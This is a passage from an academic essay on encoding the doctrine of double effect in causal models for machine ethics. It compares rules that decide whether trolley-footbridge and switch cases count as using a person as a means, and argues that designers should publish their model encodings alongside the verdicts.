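But the same is true of the switch. A single variable for "the trolley takes the side track and kills the man" is false both when the trolley takes an empty side track and everyone lives, and when it stays on the main track and the five die. As the HERA examples showed, the split footbridge and the switch can have the same equations. A rule that considers only equations, values and allowed interventions must therefore treat the two cases alike, unless the modeller allows rescuing the man on the side track but not the man from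 the bridge. The modeller would need a reason for that difference, which closeness was supposed to provide.

Newer work doesn't remove the symmetry. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes a looser kind of abstraction that puts few limits on how a modeller merges variables, and uses an error measure for how far the coarse model then differs from the fine one. Merging two facts that rarely occur separately should cause little error, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases by closeness if both men are equally unlikely to survive being hit, because merging then causes the same error in both.

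*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) objects that researchers have relied on intuition to decide which models count as abstractions of others. It gives an example in which an accepted kind of abstraction turns a model that is right about interventions into one that is wrong about them, and it proposes that abstractions should keep a model right about interventions. This proposal also favours the split encoding of the footbridge case. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) represents setting a variable as deleting the mechanism that normally determines it. A bundled model has no separate mechanism leading from the collision to the death, so there is nothing to delete when we ask what would happen if the man lived.

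### Searching for a coarser or finer encoding

The coarse rule would stop the pusher from avoiding the prohibition by splitting the collision, but a modeller can always merge a harm with whatever useful thing causes it. If "the trolley is on the side track" and "the man is dead" are a single variable, his death is a means and the rule forbids flipping the switch. If the modeller merges the removal of the womb with the death of the fetus, the rule forbids that operation too.

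The rule therefore comes close to banning any harm at all. Lindner and colleagues' planner has a separate do-no-harm principle, which rejects a plan if it ends in a harm that skipping some of its actions could have avoided. That principle forbids both pulling the lever and pushing the man, without searching through encodings. Restricting the coarse rule to faithful encodings would not help, since it would then forbid both actions or permit both, depending on the allowed interventions.

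The fine rule errs the other way. It allows the split encodings of the footbridge and the cave, as well as Hart's separation of the skull's changed shape from the child's death. Without the independence rule, it would also allow the split between being dead and not being alive. Even with that rule, a transplant surgeon could say that he needs the patient's heart outside the body and that death merely follows from removing it. The fine rule gives much the same results as the strict view of Finnis and Grisez.

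One might hope that adding detail would at least lead to a stable answer. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that it need not. Halpern considers "conservative" extensions, which add variables but keep all the relations between the old ones. The construction works as follows:

1. Start with two facts, A and B, that are both true but have nothing to do with each other. A is not a cause of B.
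2. Add a variable X that is normally true, and stipulate that B fails if A and X are both false. If we suppose that X is false, B depends on A, so A now counts as a cause of B.
3. Add a variable Y that cancels the effect of X. A is no longer a cause.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new variables, and the answer alternates forever.

Halpern calls the result "disconcerting" but doesn't think it matters much in practice, because each change to "yes" depends on an abnormal value of a new variable. If the definition ignores possibilities less normal than what actually happened, under reasonable assumptions adding variables never changes a "no" to a "yes".

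That would suit the fine rule, but the theorem doesn't cover the footbridge case, because the bundled and split models give different answers about whether the five would live if the man survived, so one is not a conservative extension of the other. Judgements of normality can also bring moral views back in. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment in which people's views on abortion affected whether they saw poor care for a fetus as abnormal, and therefore what they took to be the cause of a miscarriage. They admit that a modeller could reject any causal claim by choosing a suitable normality ranking.

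### Treating inevitable effects as intended

The foresight rule gives the same result however a modeller bundles effects. If the man's death is certain, the rule counts it as intended, whether or not it shares a variable with the blocking. But like Sidgwick's definition and Ashton's oblique intent, the rule also forbids the switch.

Khaitovich and Özgün argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that a person can intend one of two facts without intending the other, even if she knows that neither can be true without the other. In one example, a monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen who pays to avoid prosecution knows that she pays her taxes if and only if they fund ceremonies, but she intends only to pay them. Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

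In their logic, an agent intends something if it is true in every situation that would fulfil her intention and it at least partly solves the problem she is trying to solve. A clerk who has to find the ticket for train (2;13) in a pile intends to hand over that ticket. He knows that the train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but the platform and time aren't part of his problem, so he doesn't intend the customer to get a ticket for that platform or time.

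The pusher's problem is how to stop the trolley. If the modeller lists "the man blocks the trolley" as a solution but not "the man dies", the pusher intends only the blocking, even if each is certain given the other. If the modeller lists both, the pusher intends both. The logic explains well why the foresight rule misdescribes intention, but the modeller still has to specify which facts address the agent's problem.

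### Facts about a person

A rule that treats the footbridge and the switch differently needs information that their equations leave out, such as which facts concern which person. Grouping by person can also make a verdict stable, as a recent system for assigning responsibility shows. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use a signed record of messages among a group of machines and people to grade each agent's responsibility for an accident. An agent's grade is the highest given to any cause that contains one of its messages. They prove that splitting or merging an agent's messages doesn't change its grade. The signatures identify the sender of each message, so an agent can't reduce its responsibility by dividing up a command.

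The personal-use rule similarly groups facts by the person they are about. It can be written like this:

`Forbidden(a) ← About(f, p) ∧ Needs(f, a) ∧ Needs(g, f) ∧ Needs(h, f) ∧ ¬Agreed(p)`

Here *a* is the act, *f* a fact, *p* a person, *g* the agent's goal and *h* a serious harm to *p*. `Needs(y, x)` means that *x* is a but-for cause of *y*, as HERA defines it. `Needs(x, x)` holds for every true fact *x*, so *f* can also be the harm or the act. A fact is about a person if it could not be true without that person being there.

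In the footbridge case, "the man is on the track" is about the man, and the push makes it true. The rescue and his death both depend on his being there. He has not agreed, so the rule forbids the push. The rule gives the same verdict if the modeller combines the blocking with the death, or splits the collision into several parts that all require him to be on the track.

In the switch case, "the trolley is on the side track" is not about the man on that track, because it could be true if he were at home. His death is about him, but the rescue doesn't need it, so the rule permits the diversion. The two operations differ in the same way. A surgeon can't crush a child's skull without the child being there, but can remove a cancerous womb with no fetus in it.

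A modeller could try to forbid the switch by replacing the trolley's position with a single variable, "the trolley is heading for the man". But if we can move the man off the side track, this variable is false both when the trolley takes the empty side track and when it stays on the main track. The five die only in the second situation, so the variable isn't a faithful summary. Faithfulness requires separate variables for the trolley's route and the man's position, and with those the rule permits the switch. Faithfulness also requires the split encoding of the footbridge, where the rule still forbids the push. So combining the two requirements gives the usual verdicts without a criterion of closeness. None of the other four rules does as well, but the combination has its own problems.

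One problem with the rule is technical. Suppose the agent pushes two men, each heavy enough to stop the trolley alone. If either man were not pushed, the other would still save the five, so the rescue needs neither, and the rule absurdly permits pushing both. The but-for test has the same weakness in the example of the two factories on the lake. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid it by using a definition of causation that tests whether the outcome depends on each cause when the other is assumed absent. If that definition replaced `Needs`, the rule would no longer permit pushing both men.

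The cave case is harder to repair. If the encoding includes the fact "the blast hits the man", the rule forbids the dynamite, because his leaving the opening and his death both depend on that fact. A modeller could leave this fact out and derive both effects directly from lighting the fuse. The rule would then permit the dynamite, because his death doesn't depend on his leaving the opening and lighting a fuse isn't about him. Beckers and Halpern count leaving out variables as a legitimate kind of abstraction, so requiring faithfulness would not exclude this encoding.

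The rule also distinguishes between Foot's two versions of the story. It permits the blast if the man's head is inside the cave, because he would drown even without it, but forbids the blast if his head is outside.

The rule also permits Johnston's bombers, whose enemies watch only for detonations. A nuclear weapon can go off over an empty city, so the detonation isn't about the civilians. The rule permits the footbridge push too, if the modeller gives the man's body its own name and doesn't record whose body it is. The independence rule partly prevents this. A modeller who tracks the man's position can't treat the position of his living body as a separate variable, because the two can't differ. But his rucksack can be somewhere else, so using it to stop the trolley again raises the question of what counts as part of him.

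The rule needs its clause about agreement to permit ordinary medicine. Injecting the drug into Ann's body both cures and hurts her, so if her pain counts as a serious harm, the rule would forbid treating her without her consent. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) instead lets an agent use someone as a means if some goal of the action also benefits that person. It can therefore permit an amputation, but it would also permit operating on a patient who has refused. One reading of its rule would forbid throwing the switch if the modeller recorded that the diversion affects the man on the side track.

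The modeller also has to decide what counts as a harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been and below a default level of well-being. The verdict depends heavily on that default and on whose values the model uses. When a parent doesn't give a child ice cream, for example, the modeller may use the parent's values instead of the child's. A bruise from being shoved aside is harder to classify than a death, and the personal-use rule needs a threshold to tell a minor harm from a serious one.

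### Publishing the encoding with the verdict

A designer could reply that all causal modelling requires judgement, including for double effect. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a traffic accident that an engineer blames on the road, an educator on poor driving lessons and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. All three can be right, because they are interested in different variables. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that the level of detail in a model can change what counts as a cause. They prefer to see this as a reason to model carefully rather than as a defect.

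Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, make a similar case about fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to analyse failures. One represents a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, which people watching an underwater camera ring when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. Two fault trees can agree on which combinations of faults lead to a failure but differ in their intermediate steps, and under some definitions of causation they then have different causes. Caltais and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a bug", because the steps stand for real events or subsystems that someone could change.

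This defence is convincing for fish doorbells. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the choice of variables is subjective, but once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. A poor choice tends to lead to wrong predictions. In the footbridge case, however, the split encoding gives better predictions, and most published tests then permit the push. A designer who prefers the bundled encoding because it gives the popular verdict is making a moral judgement, which general remarks about the need for judgement don't justify.

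Modelling takes judgement, so modellers have good reason to show their work. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and that the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. For a double-effect program, the modeller would publish the variables and their possible values, the moral value of each fact, the people each fact is about and the interventions considered. A reader of the planner's encoding could then see at once that none of its variables has a value for a man who lands on the track and lives.

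Dennis and Fisher's smart home is an example of what this makes possible. Because the encoding listed every value, the developers could trace the system's refusal to evacuate to the cost of electricity and argue about where that cost belonged. (The personal-use rule would have let the system evacuate people under the original encoding, because using electricity doesn't seriously harm anyone.)

Designers could also publish verdicts for several encodings. Suppose a blackmailer will free his hostages only after checking that a particular man is dead. Killing that man remains a means however finely a modeller divides the shooting, as long as the variables are independent and the hostages' release depends on his death. In the footbridge case, the verdict on pushing the man changes once a modeller separates his blocking the trolley from his death. A program that reported only "forbidden" for both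 cases would hide this difference. If it also reported the verdicts under other encodings, critics of the footbridge verdict would know which premise to dispute: that the man's death and his blocking the trolley are one fact, that being hit is itself a wrong, or that nobody may use him this way without his agreement.
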